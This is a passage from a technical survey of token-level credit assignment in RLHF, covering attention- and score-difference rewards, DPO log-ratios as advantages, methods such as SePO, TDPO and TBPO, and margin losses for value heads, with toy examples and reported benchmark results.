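| Summarisation | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
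| Dialogue | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

The differences on summarisation are within the margins of error. On the dialogue task, an automatic judge preferred the attention-trained model's response to the ordinary model's 69% of the time. But splitting the reward evenly, which uses no information about individual tokens, achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain in reward. Most of the benefit on this task seems to come from spreading reward across the response, regardless of which tokens receive more.

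The paper argues that its reward is a form of potential-based shaping and so preserves the optimal policy. It uses the final score times the attention on the tokens so far as a prefix's potential. Both factors depend on how the response ends, so a prefix has no single potential. For example, if A receives 30% of the attention, its reward is 0.3 in A-G and 0 in A-H.

The rewards in every complete response still add up to the right total, but PPO credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards. Suppose A-H scored 0.5 instead of 0, and the second token received 20% of the attention in A-G and 90% in A-H. With $\lambda = 1$, G would receive 0.2 and H would receive 0.45, so PPO would train the model to write H after A even though A-G has the higher score. With $\lambda = 0.5$, G would receive 0.60 and H would receive 0.475, so G would correctly rank above H.

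The split also depends on the zero point of the reward scale, which preference labels don't determine. If the toy scores were 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 1 and 0, A would receive a negative reward in A-H. Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the whole response's score. The paper acknowledges that good and bad parts of a response are then treated the same way.

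### Splitting it by changes in the score

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply an ordinary reward model to every prefix of a response and use the change at each token:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde r_t = R(x,y) - R(x).$$

Here $R(x)$ is the model's output for the prompt alone, which cancels in any comparison of two responses to that prompt. The intermediate outputs depend only on the prefix, so they form a valid potential. Adding a constant to every output doesn't change the token rewards. A single response can have both positive and negative token rewards.

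With LLaMA-7B as the base model, PPO with these rewards scored an average of 3.475 on the question-answering dataset Nectar, compared with 1.455 for ordinary PPO and −0.428 for attention-based credit. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 59.5% of cases, compared with 33.5% for ordinary PPO.

RED's advantage over ordinary PPO was smaller with newer base models. With LLaMA3-8B, GPT-4 judged that RED won 44.5% of comparisons and lost 31.5%, while PPO won 38.0% and lost 25.5%, so their margins of wins over losses were almost equal. With Qwen2.5-7B, RED's margin was slightly smaller, at 5 points against 6.5 for PPO. The reward model scored RED higher in both cases, but the policies were trained to maximise those scores.

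### Splitting it by sentence, then by token

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that judges respond to whole claims and that noise in their labels makes direct token rewards unstable. Their method divides the score among sentences first:

1. Replace sentence $i$ with several variants and record the change in the score and in the sentence's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning.
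2. Fit a vector $v_i$ that predicts the change in score from the change in embedding.
3. Collect the inner products of these vectors in a matrix, $M_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j$, and find positive coefficients $b$ such that $b_i u_i = 1$ for every sentence, where $u = Mb$. This condition comes from Nash bargaining, a model of how parties share a joint gain.
4. Give sentence $i$ the reward $R_i = R(x,y)\, u_i / \sum_j u_j$.
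5. Give token $t$ of that sentence the reward $c_{i,t} R_i$. The weights $c_{i,t}$ are positive, sum to 1 within the sentence and come from a small network that trains alongside the policy.

Both sets of shares sum to 1, so the formula preserves the total. The implementation applies the token weights to PPO's advantages and clips them, so the training signal may not preserve the total exactly.

To illustrate the bargaining step, suppose a response has two sentences whose vectors are perpendicular and have lengths 2 and 1. The solution is $b = (0.5, 1)$ and $u = (2, 1)$, so the sentences receive two thirds and one third of the score. If one sentence lowered the score instead of raising it, its vector would be reversed, but the result would be the same. As with attention, the method can measure how strongly a sentence affects the score without identifying whether the effect is positive or negative.

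In tests with a 9-billion-parameter policy, responses from S2T-RLHF won 51.5% of comparisons against those from attention-based credit and lost 38.0%, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With a separate reward model as the judge, they won 48.7% and lost 43.8%. The S2T-RLHF policy reached a higher reward than ordinary RLHF but also moved further from the reference model, which may account for part of the gain.

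### A preserved total and a correct division

In the toy model, these methods can preserve the total and still miss a token's contribution. The score depends only on the last token, so a perfect reward model's attention could fall entirely on that token, leaving A with no credit. Replacing A with B in A-G leaves the score at 1, so a perturbation test finds no effect either. Yet writing A instead of B raises the probability of a final G from 0.3 to 0.8. A contributes through its effect on what the policy writes next, which attention and perturbation miss because they measure only how the reward model responds to a fixed text.

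Attention is a doubtful measure of importance even for a fixed text. *SCAR* (2025) calls it a heuristic proxy and uses Shapley values instead. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that segment is added, over all possible orders of adding the segments. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses attention from a model that predicts future states, but only in an auxiliary loss alongside the usual preference loss. It cautions that importance for prediction is not the same as reward.

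RED's differences would be the right credit if the intermediate outputs were prefix values. There is no reason to expect this from ordinary reward training, and Nikulkov found that such outputs were close to chance halfway through a response. If the outputs were −1 for A and 2 for B, RED would reproduce the toy model's bad potentials. Shaping would still preserve the optimal policy, so its preservation is not evidence that the token rewards are accurate.

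Better policies after training are also weak evidence that a method divides the reward accurately. Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's token rewards, as large as the variation within each response, and adjusted the last reward to preserve the total. Training with these noisy rewards still gave better results than training with the sparse reward. This does show robustness, as they say, but it also shows that a method can beat ordinary PPO with a rather inaccurate division.

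Poor token rewards can make a model worse, however. When Yin and colleagues used an ordinary reward model to score segments during PPO, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 18.89% before training to 14.39%. Their method apparently sums the scores directly, while RED takes differences between them, so the experiment tests the reward model's intermediate outputs and not RED's formula.

### Choosing the unit and the aggregation

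Yin and colleagues also compare the units most directly. For each unit, they trained a reward model and then a policy, starting from a 3.8-billion-parameter model. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests.

| Unit | AlpacaEval win rate (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard win rate | Average AlpacaEval response (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 27.05% | 31.3% | 2,164 |
| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.8% | 2,626 |
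| Segment | 31.05% | 34.0% | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.82% | 27.2% | 1,940 |

Segments did best on both benchmarks, and did so again with an 8-billion-parameter model. Single tokens beat whole responses on both benchmarks with the larger model, but only on AlpacaEval with the smaller one. Lowering the entropy cutoff to 1.5 shortened the segments and produced weaker policies than cutoffs that gave segments of 10 to 22 tokens.

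The best way to distribute a segment's reward depended on the benchmark. Placing the whole reward on one token gives the same total as splitting it evenly, but it lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 25.98%, raised the Arena-Hard win rate to 39.1%, and produced longer responses. Repeating the full reward on every token multiplies each segment's total by its length. This produced much shorter responses and did worse on both benchmarks.

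Chen and colleagues found that token weights alone were more prone to early instability than sentence shares alone under aggressive training settings, but led to higher rewards later in training. Sentences are therefore the safer unit when labels are noisy or learning rates are high. Tokens make more sense when a single word, such as a negation or a number, can make a sentence right or wrong.

The rule for combining rewards should match what makes a response good. A sum suits responses in which each part contributes separately, especially if token rewards can be negative so that padding lowers the score. PPO also maximises a sum of rewards. An average suits preferences for consistent quality among responses of different lengths, but it penalises useful additions that score below the response's average, and its rewards need centring before PPO sums them. The soft maximum is reasonable for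 short texts of fixed length in which one word may decide the outcome. For proofs and calculations, the weakest-link rule is closest to how a marker judges the result, provided that the solutions don't contain mistakes that are corrected later.

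## Reading token rewards from a model's log-probabilities

A model trained with DPO provides a reward for every token without further training. This log-ratio reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the token's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. Computing it for a finished response takes one pass through each model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed in *From r to Q* that, if training succeeded completely, this reward would equal the token's advantage in the KL-penalised RLHF problem.

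### The log-ratio as an advantage

The problem is to maximise the expected score minus a penalty for departing from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[R(x,y) - \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\Big].$$

Put the whole score on the last token. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected reward still available from prefix $s$, after subtracting the penalties still to come. It is zero once the response is complete. Let $Q^*(s,y) = r(s,y) + V^*(s \oplus y)$ be the corresponding quantity when the next token is $y$, before subtracting the penalty on $y$ itself. At each prefix, the best policy maximises

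$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid s)\Big[Q^*(s,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)}\Big].$$

This is the same kind of problem that DPO solves for whole responses, so its solution has the same form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\,e^{(Q^*(s,y) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives the result:

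$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = Q^*(s_t,y_t) - V^*(s_t) = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the original reward plus a difference of potentials, so the log-ratios are one of many token-level reward allocations that fit the same preferences. Their running sum after an unfinished prefix $s$ is $V^*(s) - V^*(x)$, which is the prefix's value minus a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. Over a complete response, the sum is $R(x,y) - V^*(x)$.

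The recursion for $V^*$ is older than DPO. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) used it, with an entropy bonus and no reference model, to derive optimal token values for sequence prediction by working backwards from the last token. Rafailov and colleagues linked it to preferences by showing that substituting the summed log-ratios into the Bradley-Terry model gives exactly the DPO loss. Their definition of $Q^*$ also includes the term $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so a model's logits (its raw next-token scores) are its Q-values up to scale and a shift that depends on the prefix. This explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function*.

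In the running example, take the original policy as the reference model and set $\beta = 1$. The values are

$$V^*(A) = \log(0.8e + 0.2) = 0.865, \qquad V^*(B) = \log(0.3e + 0.7) = 0.416,$$
$$V^*(x) = \log(0.5\,e^{0.865} + 0.5\,e^{0.416}) = 0.665.$$

In the response A-H, the log-ratio reward is $0.865 - 0.665 = +0.200$ for token A and $0 - 0.865 = -0.865$ for token H. These rewards sum to $-0.665$, which is the actual score of 0 minus the starting value of 0.665. Rewards for the other tokens are calculated the same way.

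| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio reward | Advantage under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.610 | +0.200 | +0.25 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.390 | −0.250 | −0.25 |
| G after A | 0.8 | 0.916 | +0.135 | +0.20 |
| H after A | 0.2 | 0.084 | −0.865 | −0.80 |
| G after B | 0.3 | 0.538 | +0.584 | +0.70 |
| H after B | 0.7 | 0.462 | −0.416 | −0.30 |

The signs match those of the ordinary advantages, but the sizes differ because the continuation policy is different. The value after A is 0.865 if the optimal policy writes the second token, which is that policy's expected score of 0.916 minus an expected penalty of 0.051. Values like this are called soft values, and they lie between the expected score under the reference policy (0.8) and the best possible score (1).

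The coefficient $\beta$ determines where in that range they lie. With $\beta = 0.1$, the soft values are 0.978 after A and 0.880 after B, and A's reward shrinks from +0.200 to +0.037. The penalty is weak enough that the policy can write G almost every time, so starting with B does little harm. H after A still has a reward of −0.978. A small $\beta$ relative to the spread of scores therefore shifts credit away from early choices that a better writer could recover from.

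A token can have a negative log-ratio without being a poor choice. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average log-ratio over tokens drawn from the reference model is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions. A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is at or below zero. After A, for example, it is $0.8 \times 0.135 - 0.2 \times 0.865 = -0.065$. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why the probability of chosen responses often falls during DPO. Practitioners commonly fine-tune the reference model on those responses first, which makes them typical of the reference model, so any movement away from it lowers their probability on average.

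A token's log-ratio reward also can't exceed $-\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, because no probability can exceed 1. A token to which the reference model already gives probability 0.99 can get a reward of at most about $0.01\beta$, however essential it is to the response. This limit makes sense for an advantage, since writing what the reference model would have written anyway is hardly an improvement, but it makes the log-ratio a poor measure of a token's importance.

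### Complete knowledge and finite data

The table contains a single set of rewards, although response-level labels alone would allow many. The difference comes from the model itself: next-token probabilities must sum to 1, so any log-ratio reward $\hat r$ satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\,e^{\hat r(s,y)/\beta} = 1$$

at every prefix.

These conditions leave only one solution. Suppose two sets of log-ratio rewards imply the same preferences. They differ by a potential $\Phi$ that is zero at the bare prompt and equals some constant $c$ at every complete response. If any next token would complete a prefix $s$, substituting both sets of rewards into the condition above gives $e^{(c - \Phi(s))/\beta} = 1$, so $\Phi(s) = c$. The same argument applies to prefixes one token shorter, and so on back to the prompt, where $\Phi$ is zero. Hence $c = 0$ and the two sets are identical. In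 the toy model, three conditions (at the prompt, after A and after B) fix the three free numbers.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that log-ratios can represent any set of Bradley-Terry preferences over complete responses. They describe this as the ability to represent any dense reward function, which is true only up to equivalence. If the true reward in the toy model were entirely on the last token, A's true reward would be 0, but its exact log-ratio would still be +0.200.

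Both results assume that the score difference between every pair of responses is known. With finite data, the condition at each prefix restricts the token rewards much less. Suppose the only training pair is A-G preferred to B-H, and a model must fit the correct score difference of 1. The rewards in the table do this, since $0.335 - (-0.665) = 1$. A model could instead raise the probability of A to 0.731 and leave the second-token probabilities unchanged, which gives A a reward of +0.380 and B a reward of −0.620. Or it could change only the probabilities after B, lowering that of H from 0.7 to 0.258. In all three cases, the probabilities at each prefix sum to 1 and the model fits the pair equally well.

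More pairs would rule out the wrong answers in the toy model, which has only four responses. Real responses to the same prompt may share a short opening, but once they diverge, each later prefix usually occurs only once in the data. A pair of 500-token responses therefore contributes about 1,000 log-ratios but only one comparison. At a prefix that occurs once, the sum-to-one condition only requires that any probability taken from the written token go to other tokens, for which there are no labels.

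In practice, how credit is divided among tokens depends on how the network generalises. The DPO gradient weights the log-probability of every token in the chosen response by the same positive factor, and that of every token in the rejected response by the same negative factor. Tokens can therefore receive different credit only because tokens and contexts recur. Updates to a phrase that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses roughly cancel, while a phrase more common in chosen responses accumulates reward.

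There is some evidence that token rewards can be read from a model's log-probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then planted errors in a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios were low at the altered words and changed little elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues call this a qualitative observation, and DPO may have merely made the model more confident in its usual predictions. In that case, any surprising word would have a low log-ratio, whether or not the model had learned to prefer accurate summaries. Planting words that are surprising but correct would help to separate the two explanations.

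### Log-ratios in further training

*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) uses the log-ratios as a dense reward. A first model is trained with DPO, and PPO then trains a policy in which each token earns

$$\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

along with the usual penalty for drift. In A-H, PPO would have a reward of +0.200 for A as soon as the policy wrote it, instead of relying on a critic to work out that A was a good start.

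In theory, running PPO on these token rewards adds nothing to a perfect DPO model. If the penalty has the same coefficient as the reward, the two combine to $-\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{DPO}})$ per token, and the expected total is highest when the policy equals the DPO model. Any improvement must come from outside this calculation, such as from a different balance between reward and penalty, an additional reward signal, or PPO's use of fresh responses where DPO uses a fixed set. If the DPO model's implied scores are wrong, PPO will optimise for those errors too.

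Other methods use the log-ratio to decide which tokens to train on. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, were motivated by token ratings from GPT-4. On an instruction-following dataset, the highest-rated 35.6% of tokens in chosen responses accounted for 80% of the total reward. Their method, SePO, has three steps:

1. Train a small "oracle" model with DPO on a random part of the preference data.
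2. Compute the log-ratio between the oracle and its reference model for every token. Keep the highest $k$% in each chosen response and the lowest $k$% in each rejected one.
3. Train the target policy on the selected tokens alone, with the loss $-\log\sigma(\hat u_c - \hat u_r)$, where $\hat u$ is a constant times the average log-probability of a response's selected tokens.

For the pair A-G and B-H at $k = 50$, SePO would raise the probability of A in the chosen response and lower that of H in the rejected one. SePO selects tokens by the order of their log-ratios within a response, so errors in the overall scale of the log-ratios don't change the selection. SePO outperformed its baselines on three benchmarks while training on 30% of the tokens, and the policy could have up to 16.8 times as many parameters as the oracle.

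The paper also offers a proof that an oracle trained on part of the data gives a pessimistic estimate of the full reward. The proof assumes that averaging the policies trained on many random subsets would give the policy trained on the whole dataset. This assumption isn't true of DPO in general, so the support for using a small oracle comes from the experiments.

A softer alternative is to keep all tokens and weight them. *TIS-DPO* and TGDPO both multiply each log-ratio in the DPO loss by a weight $w_t$:

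$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t}\beta\,w_{c,t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid s_{c,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{c,t} \mid s_{c,t})} - \sum_{t}\beta\,w_{r,t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{r,t} \mid s_{r,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{r,t} \mid s_{r,t})}\Big).$$

*TIS-DPO* estimates the weights by comparing a token's probability under two models, one more likely to produce good responses and the other bad ones. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set each weight to a positive function of an existing token reward, $w_t = f(\hat r(s_t,y_t))$, and in practice take $\hat r$ from the log-ratios of a DPO model. They report gains of up to 7.5 points on MT-Bench, 6.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard.

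TGDPO's derivation is less well supported than its results. It replaces the whole-response problem with a separate problem for each token, in which the policy maximises only that token's reward minus its penalty. The solution then depends on how the true reward is divided among the tokens, which preference labels don't determine. In the toy model, the solution would leave A and B at 0.5 each if all the reward were on the last token, but would favour A if the reward were divided according to value differences. In the full problem, both divisions lead to the same policy.

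T-REG adds a regulariser to the ordinary DPO loss. The language model generates rough token rewards itself, by comparing each token's probability under a prompt for a better response with its probability under a prompt for a worse one. The regulariser pulls the DPO log-ratios towards these rewards. This addresses the shortage of constraints by giving every token a target, but the targets are only as good as the model's ability to tell better responses from worse ones.

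### Correctness labels in place of preferences

Log-ratio rewards don't require pairs. Implicit PRM (a process reward model, or PRM, scores the steps of a solution) learns them from solutions marked correct or incorrect. It treats the summed log-ratio $\hat r(x,y)$ as the evidence that a solution is correct and applies a cross-entropy loss:

$$-\ell\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)\big) - (1-\ell)\log\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r(x,y))\big).$$

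The label $\ell$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one. After training, the log-ratio of each token or step serves as its reward. PRIME continues this training during reinforcement learning, using the policy's latest solutions and their correctness labels, so the token rewards can adapt as the policy changes.

Without pairs, the constant $V^*(x)$ no longer cancels, which limits the values the summed log-ratios can take. The average of $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses must be 1. In the toy model, 55% of those responses end in G, so if all of them have the same sum, it can be at most $\beta\log(1/0.55) \approx 0.6\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, this caps the implied probability of correctness at 0.645, even though every response ending in G is correct. The sums can still rank the responses properly, but they can't be relied on as calibrated probabilities unless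 the model also has a separate constant for each prompt. A later method, IPVRM, trains the running log-ratio at every prefix, not just the sum at the end.

### Advantages under the reference model

*Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, or TDPO, starts from a different objective. At each prefix, it looks for the next-token distribution that is best if the reference model writes everything afterwards. Zeng and colleagues show that the solution satisfies

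$$A^{\text{ref}}(s,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)} + \beta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big).$$

Adding the KL term to the log-ratios makes them average zero under the reference model. In the toy model, the KL term after A is 0.065, and adding it to the log-ratios of +0.135 and −0.865 gives the ordinary advantages, +0.20 and −0.80. At the first token, the TDPO solution has log-ratios of +0.219 and −0.281 and a KL term of 0.031, so the sums are +0.25 and −0.25.

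Since preferences between complete responses depend on the difference between their summed advantages, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TDPO}_1} = -\log\sigma(u - \delta), \qquad \delta = \beta D_{\text{seq}}(y_r) - \beta D_{\text{seq}}(y_c),$$

where $u$ is the usual DPO margin and $D_{\text{seq}}(y)$ is the sum of the KL terms at the prefixes of response $y$. One way to lower this loss is to increase the divergence along the chosen response, which Zeng and colleagues did not want. Their second version, TDPO2, therefore blocks the gradient through $D_{\text{seq}}(y_c)$ and multiplies $\delta$ by a coefficient, set to 0.5 in most of the experiments.

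On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's accuracy against the chosen responses was 59.43% with DPO, 60.08% with TDPO1 and 67.33% with TDPO2. Output entropy, a measure of diversity, was 3.196, 4.727 and 4.915, respectively. Most of the accuracy gain came with TDPO2's changes. With a coefficient of 0.5, TDPO2's token scores include only half of the KL correction, so the version that performed best no longer estimates the advantages that motivated the method.

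### A preference model for each token

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, object that TDPO and *TIS-DPO* still assume a Bradley-Terry model of complete responses and merely redistribute its signal. Good decisions at each prefix are then an indirect result of the training objective. Their own method, TBPO, assumes a Bradley-Terry model at every token position:

$$P(y_{c,t} \succ y_{r,t} \mid s_{c,t}, s_{r,t}) = \sigma\big(S(s_{c,t},y_{c,t}) - S(s_{r,t},y_{r,t})\big).$$

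The score $S$ is the reference model's Q-value in one variant, TBPO-Q, and its advantage in the other, TBPO-A. The two tokens follow different prefixes, so terms that depend on the prefix don't cancel. The margin at position $t$ has to include them:

$$m_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{c,t} \mid s_{c,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{c,t} \mid s_{c,t})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{r,t} \mid s_{r,t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{r,t} \mid s_{r,t})} + \beta\big[b(s_{c,t}) - b(s_{r,t})\big].$$

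In TBPO-Q, $b$ is the log of the normalising constant at the prefix, which a small extra head learns to predict. In TBPO-A, $b$ is the KL term from TDPO, estimated from the two models' probabilities. Training averages a loss on $m_t$ over positions up to the length of the shorter response, so the remaining tokens in the longer one have no effect.

The objection is weaker in theory than in practice. The derivation from Rafailov and colleagues shows that, with complete knowledge of the scores, the optimum of the response-level objective is already optimal at every prefix. With finite data, local decisions can be poor, but TBPO has no additional labels to correct them, since it applies one response-level label at every position.

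This is a reasonable approximation when each position is considered separately. Suppose the reference model completes two responses, one beginning with A and the other with B, and a judge in the toy model compares them. TBPO-Q predicts that the judge will prefer the response beginning with A with probability $\sigma(0.8 - 0.3) = 0.622$, while the exact probability is 0.616. At the second position of A-G and B-H, TBPO-Q gives $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, which is the correct probability for the complete responses. TBPO-A gives $\sigma(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.622$ because advantages leave out the difference in value between the prefixes A and B.

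Combining the positions is harder to justify. Nguyen and colleagues define the preference between two longer pieces of text as the product of the token-level probabilities, as though each position were judged independently. Under TBPO-Q, the product is $0.622 \times 0.731 = 0.455$ for A-G over B-H and 0.102 for B-H over A-G, but the two should add up to 1. The paper's proof that TBPO recovers the optimal policy assumes that the token-level model is correct, so it doesn't show whether ordinary preference labels follow that model.

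The experimental results are better than this suggests. Nguyen and colleagues trained two models with each method and averaged their scores on six tests of general ability.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| *TIS-DPO* | 59.66 | 66.82 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |

Both variants of TBPO outperformed the other methods with both models. Their largest gains over DPO included those on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, and, with Llama, on the science questions in ARC. The older methods were less consistent, with TDPO scoring below DPO with Mistral but above it with Llama. On Anthropic's dialogue data, TBPO won more comparisons than its competitors while giving shorter responses. These results do not measure the accuracy of the token scores. TBPO differs from DPO in its loss function, its averaging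 over positions and its treatment of long responses, any of which could contribute to the gains.

### Generalisation to new responses

Log-ratio rewards are most useful if they remain accurate on responses outside the training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared them with a reward model that has an explicit output head. They trained both kinds on the same preference data, across three base models and three datasets, and measured how often each ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of experiments. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. The log-ratio model's accuracy averaged 3 percentage points lower across five kinds of distribution shift, and was 7 points lower at worst.

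Differences of this size can affect training. Lin and colleagues also ran two more rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model, using either the explicit reward model or the log-ratio model to label the new responses. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.13% with the log-ratio model's.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traced the gap to the log-ratio model's reliance on particular words. In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, with four wordings of each. The explicit and log-ratio reward models both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model was still perfect, but the log-ratio model was right only about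 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had taught the log-ratio model to prefer the wrong paraphrases.

A simplified case shows why words missing from the training data are a problem. Suppose every response is one token long, and training changes only the output layer, which turns the network's internal representation into next-token scores. Raising the score of "yes" and lowering that of "no" leaves the relative probabilities of "certainly" and "never" unchanged, because neither appears in the data and they share the same denominator. Razin and colleagues prove that the log-ratio model can therefore never learn to rank one above the other. An explicit head scores a representation of the response itself, so it can rank "certainly" above "never" if the network represents "certainly" much as it represents "yes".

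In longer responses the effect can reverse the ranking. When the model learns to write one word in a given context, it takes probability from other words that would also fit there. A paraphrase of a chosen response contains many such words, so its reward can fall while the reward of the original rises. This happens because the data is limited. At the exact optimum, two words that lead to equally good continuations have the same log-ratio.

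Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on two larger datasets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH (mathematical solutions).

| Training data | Test data | Explicit head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
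| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is the best evidence for log-ratio rewards. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, they were about 10 points more accurate, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. Their weakness is therefore specific to changes of wording. Razin and colleagues also found a gap of more than 10 points on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, whereas Lin and colleagues found no consistent gap within their training datasets. Different base models and training settings may account for this disagreement.

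Both studies ranked complete responses and didn't test how the reward divides among tokens, but their results still cast doubt on the token rewards. If a response's total falls when someone rewords it without changing its meaning, at least some of its token rewards must have changed for the wrong reason. Methods that apply the log-ratios only to the training responses, as SePO can when its oracle comes from the same dataset, are less exposed to this problem than PPO, which constantly produces new wordings. Updating the reward model on recent responses, as PRIME does, should also help.

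A log-ratio model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues showed this on the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start, where producing a solution is much harder than checking one. The log-ratio model identified valid routes in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the explicit model, but couldn't produce a single valid route. This counts against some researchers' suggestion that log-ratio models do worse because they have to learn both skills. The gap between the two kinds of model also remained when Razin and colleagues trained explicit heads on the representations at every intermediate token, so depending on the network's representations of unfinished text doesn't appear to be what makes a reward model generalise poorly.

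## Training a value head to rank prefixes with a margin loss

A value head can score unfinished responses without relying on the probabilities of particular words. It returns one number at each token position, and training on pairs of prefixes can teach it to give the more promising prefix the higher number. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose pairs of prefixes that continue the same prompt.
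2. Label one prefix in each pair as better, using preferences between complete responses, the outcomes of sampled continuations or another model's scores.
3. Attach the head, usually a linear layer or a small network, to the hidden state at the last token of the prefix. The hidden state is the vector that the language model computes at each position.
4. Train the head with a loss that falls as the better prefix's score rises above the worse one's.
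5. Add a term that controls the scale of the scores, such as regression towards estimated success rates.

### Three losses for a pair of prefixes

Let $\Delta$ be the score of the prefix with the better label minus the score of the other, and let $\gamma$ be the margin, a gap the designer sets in advance. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the two scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so $\Delta = 0.2$.

| Loss | Formula | Loss | Gradient size |
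|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0, \gamma - \Delta)$ | 0.80 | 1 |
| Logistic | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Logistic with a margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - \gamma)$ | 1.17 | 0.69 |

The gradient size measures how hard the loss pushes the scores apart. The hinge loss pushes at full strength until the gap reaches $\gamma$, then stops. The logistic loss never stops pushing, but its gradient shrinks to 0.27 at a gap of 1 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. Adding a margin of 1 to the logistic loss delays this weakening, so a pair with a gap of 1 gets the same gradient as a pair with no gap would get without the margin.

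The term "margin loss" can mean any of these losses, including the plain logistic loss, which has no fixed gap. IPVRM applies a margin to single prefixes instead of pairs.

### What each loss learns

Labels for the same two prefixes can disagree, because each outcome depends on how the response continues. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the labels favour prefix $a$ over prefix $b$, and let $\Delta = V(a) - V(b)$. Training then minimises

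$$p\,\ell(\Delta) + (1-p)\,\ell(-\Delta),$$

where $\ell$ is the chosen loss. For the logistic loss, the derivative is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the best gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

This has a simple meaning when outcomes are binary. Complete each prefix once, independently, and drop the pair if both responses succeed or both fail. If the success probabilities are $q_a$ and $q_b$, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q_a(1-q_b)}{q_b(1-q_a)}, \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{q_a}{1-q_a} - \log\frac{q_b}{1-q_b}.$$

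Training with the logistic loss therefore fits the value head to each prefix's log-odds of success, up to a constant that all prefixes of the prompt share. In the toy model, the log-odds of A and B differ by $\log(0.8/0.2) - \log(0.3/0.7) = 2.23$.

The hinge's average loss, by contrast, has a constant slope of $1 - 2p$ between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. If more than half of the labels favour $a$, the loss falls until the gap reaches $\gamma$, and any contrary labels make it rise beyond that point. If more than half favour $b$, the same happens at $-\gamma$. A 51% majority and a 99% majority therefore lead to the same gap, so for a single pair the hinge preserves the order but not the size of the difference.

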